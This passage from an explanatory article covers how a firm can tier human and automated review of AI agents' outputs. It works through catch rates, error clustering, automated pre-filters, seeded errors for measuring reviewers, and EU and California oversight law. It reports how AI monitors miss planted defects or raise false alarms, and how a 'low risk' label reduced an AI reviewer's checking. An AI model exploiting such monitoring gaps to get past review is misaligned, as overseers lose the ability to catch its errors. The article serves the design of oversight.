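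At a catch rate of 28%, the break-even rate for large payments rises to 2.7%, just below the actual 3%, so every type stays in the same tier. But the loss prevented falls from $15,680 a day to about $6,270. Nearly all of that drop comes from the ten database changes, so teaching reviewers what to look for in those changes is worth far more than adding reviewers for emails.

How reviewers work also affects what they catch. *VADE* (2026) tested whether an inspector reading an original analysis would find defects that an independent second analysis had exposed. The inspector found 57% of them and missed 32% entirely, because an analysis can be wrong and still be internally consistent. The test favours the second analysis, since it left out any defects that the second analysis had missed. Even so, a person checking a payment might catch more errors by working out the amount from the invoice before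 looking at the agent's figure.

#### Shorter reviews

The break-even rule assumes that a review takes a fixed amount of work, but a quick check may be worth its cost even when a full review isn't. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up the evidence for each line of a draft. With one lookup, the reviewer caught about a third of the planted defects, and with nine it caught all of them. If a person could catch a third as many email errors in a ninth of the time, each check would take 27 seconds, cost 67 cents and save $1.17. Checking every email quickly would then save more than it cost, although people may not choose where to look as well as that model did.

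The same experiment shows why it may be unwise to tell reviewers which tier an output is in. When the true error rate was 30% but the prompt gave it as 3%, the AI reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft. A label such as "low risk" might have a similar effect on people.

#### One error in many outputs

Suppose the ten database changes are one script, which the agent runs on ten customers' databases. On one day in 25 the script is wrong and all ten changes fail. The average loss is still $20,000 a day, but reading the script once takes 30 minutes and prevents as much of that loss as reading all ten changes did in 300. However, an undetected error now costs $500,000. The firm could limit that loss by running the script on one database first and waiting to see whether it works.

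Errors may also cluster within a type. Prove AI describes a firm that samples 200 of 40,000 invoices and finds three bad ones. If all three come from one supplier, the agent may be misreading that supplier's layout every time and handling the rest correctly. Reading a few more of that supplier's invoices would confirm this much faster than drawing a larger random sample. When a sampled email is wrong, the reviewer should likewise read others from the same template. If every email from that template is wrong, each review costs $6 and saves $70.

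### Putting an automated reviewer first

An automated reviewer can check every output and pass only suspicious ones to a person. Suppose it costs 20 cents per output and flags 60% of faulty outputs and 5% of good ones. People still catch 70% of the defects in the outputs they read.

| Output | Net gain per day if a person reads all | Net gain per day if a person reads only flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
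| Database changes | $13,550 | $8,366 |
| Large payments | $1,080 | $960 |
| Customer emails | −$625 | $359 |
| Code clean-ups | −$1,500 | $921 |
| Internal notes | −$2,110 | −$228 |

Human review of emails is now worthwhile because 39% of the flagged emails are faulty, compared with 5% of all emails. A person reads about 19 a day instead of 250. The firm should still sample the emails that the program passes, or it won't notice if the program starts missing more faulty ones.

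The firm should run the program on every database change and also have a person read each one. If the two miss different defects, together they catch 88%, and adding the program prevents another $3,600 of expected loss a day for $2 in computing. Using the program as a filter would save about 280 minutes of review but let through another $5,600 of expected loss a day.

False alarms can cancel the benefit of a filter. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), several AI models reviewed scientific code. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached them, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The model that caught the most defects also raised the most false alarms. A filter with that model's error rates would send about 150 of the 250 emails to people, costing $900 to prevent about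 $856 of loss. Its false alarms would matter much less on database changes, which a person reads anyway.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Since so much depends on the catch rate, the firm should measure it by seeding the review queue with the kinds of error its agents make. For a database change or a payment, it is safest to alter only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts.

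About 80 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 70% to within ten percentage points. At one a day, that takes four months. Judging each reviewer separately takes much longer. Airports have the same difficulty with the fake weapons they plant in luggage scans. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results and using a large set of images that represents the items screeners need to find.

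Planted errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that inserted 100 errors into research papers. AI models easily caught the first set, so it revealed nothing about their weaknesses. Making the errors hard enough to find sometimes meant deleting text, because reviewers find omissions harder to notice. An agent's email can also fail by omission, for instance by leaving out a cancellation fee.

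A reviewer should get credit only for finding the planted error itself. In the astrophysics test, the AI reviewer rejected 46 faulty changes but gave the right reason for only 44. The firm should also include some outputs it knows to be correct, to measure false alarms.

The catch rate a firm measures depends on where it plants the errors. If it plants email errors only in the human reviewers' queue, it will measure a catch rate of 70%. But the program that screens emails before they reach the reviewers flags only 60% of faulty ones, so the whole process catches 42%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes planting flaws across all of an AI company's agent activity and counting those that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. Less than 0.01% of that activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so testing only the human reviewers would cover very little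 of it.

Planting one error a day among the database changes raises the share of faulty changes from 4% to about 13%. Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the measured catch rate may hold only while the firm keeps planting them.

### Exceptions to the formula

Some losses, such as a patient's death after an agent changes a drug dose, are too grave to put a monetary value on. A firm should keep outputs that could cause such losses under full review, even if their defect rate is low. Even full review may not be enough. In the example, reviewers read every database change and still missed a faulty one about every eight working days. For the gravest losses, the firm should remove the agent's ability to take the action, or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing the fault.

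A new kind of work has no known defect rate. Suppose the agents start writing 20 contract summaries a day, each taking five minutes to review, and an error costs $1,000. The break-even error rate is 1.1%. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, they would have to read 400 summaries without finding one before the firm could be 95% confident that the true rate was below break-even. The firm would therefore need 20 days of full review, at $150 a day, before it could switch to sampling.

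#### Outputs that the law requires a person to oversee

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). None of the five types in the example is clearly in this group, but ranking job applicants would be. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

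The Act does not generally require a person to review every output, which leaves room for tiers of review. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the oversight rule, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two qualified people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities.

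The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, so a firm can't satisfy the Act by letting just anyone approve outputs. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines that adding a person also doesn't take a system out of the high-risk group.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Commission has proposed replacing this right with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed their negotiating position on the wider package. The change was not yet law, so a firm should still plan around the existing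 right.

Some laws require a person to make every decision of a certain kind. California's SB 1120, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. If an insurer's agent drafts 100 such denials a day, a clinician has to decide all 100, even if the agent is rarely wrong.
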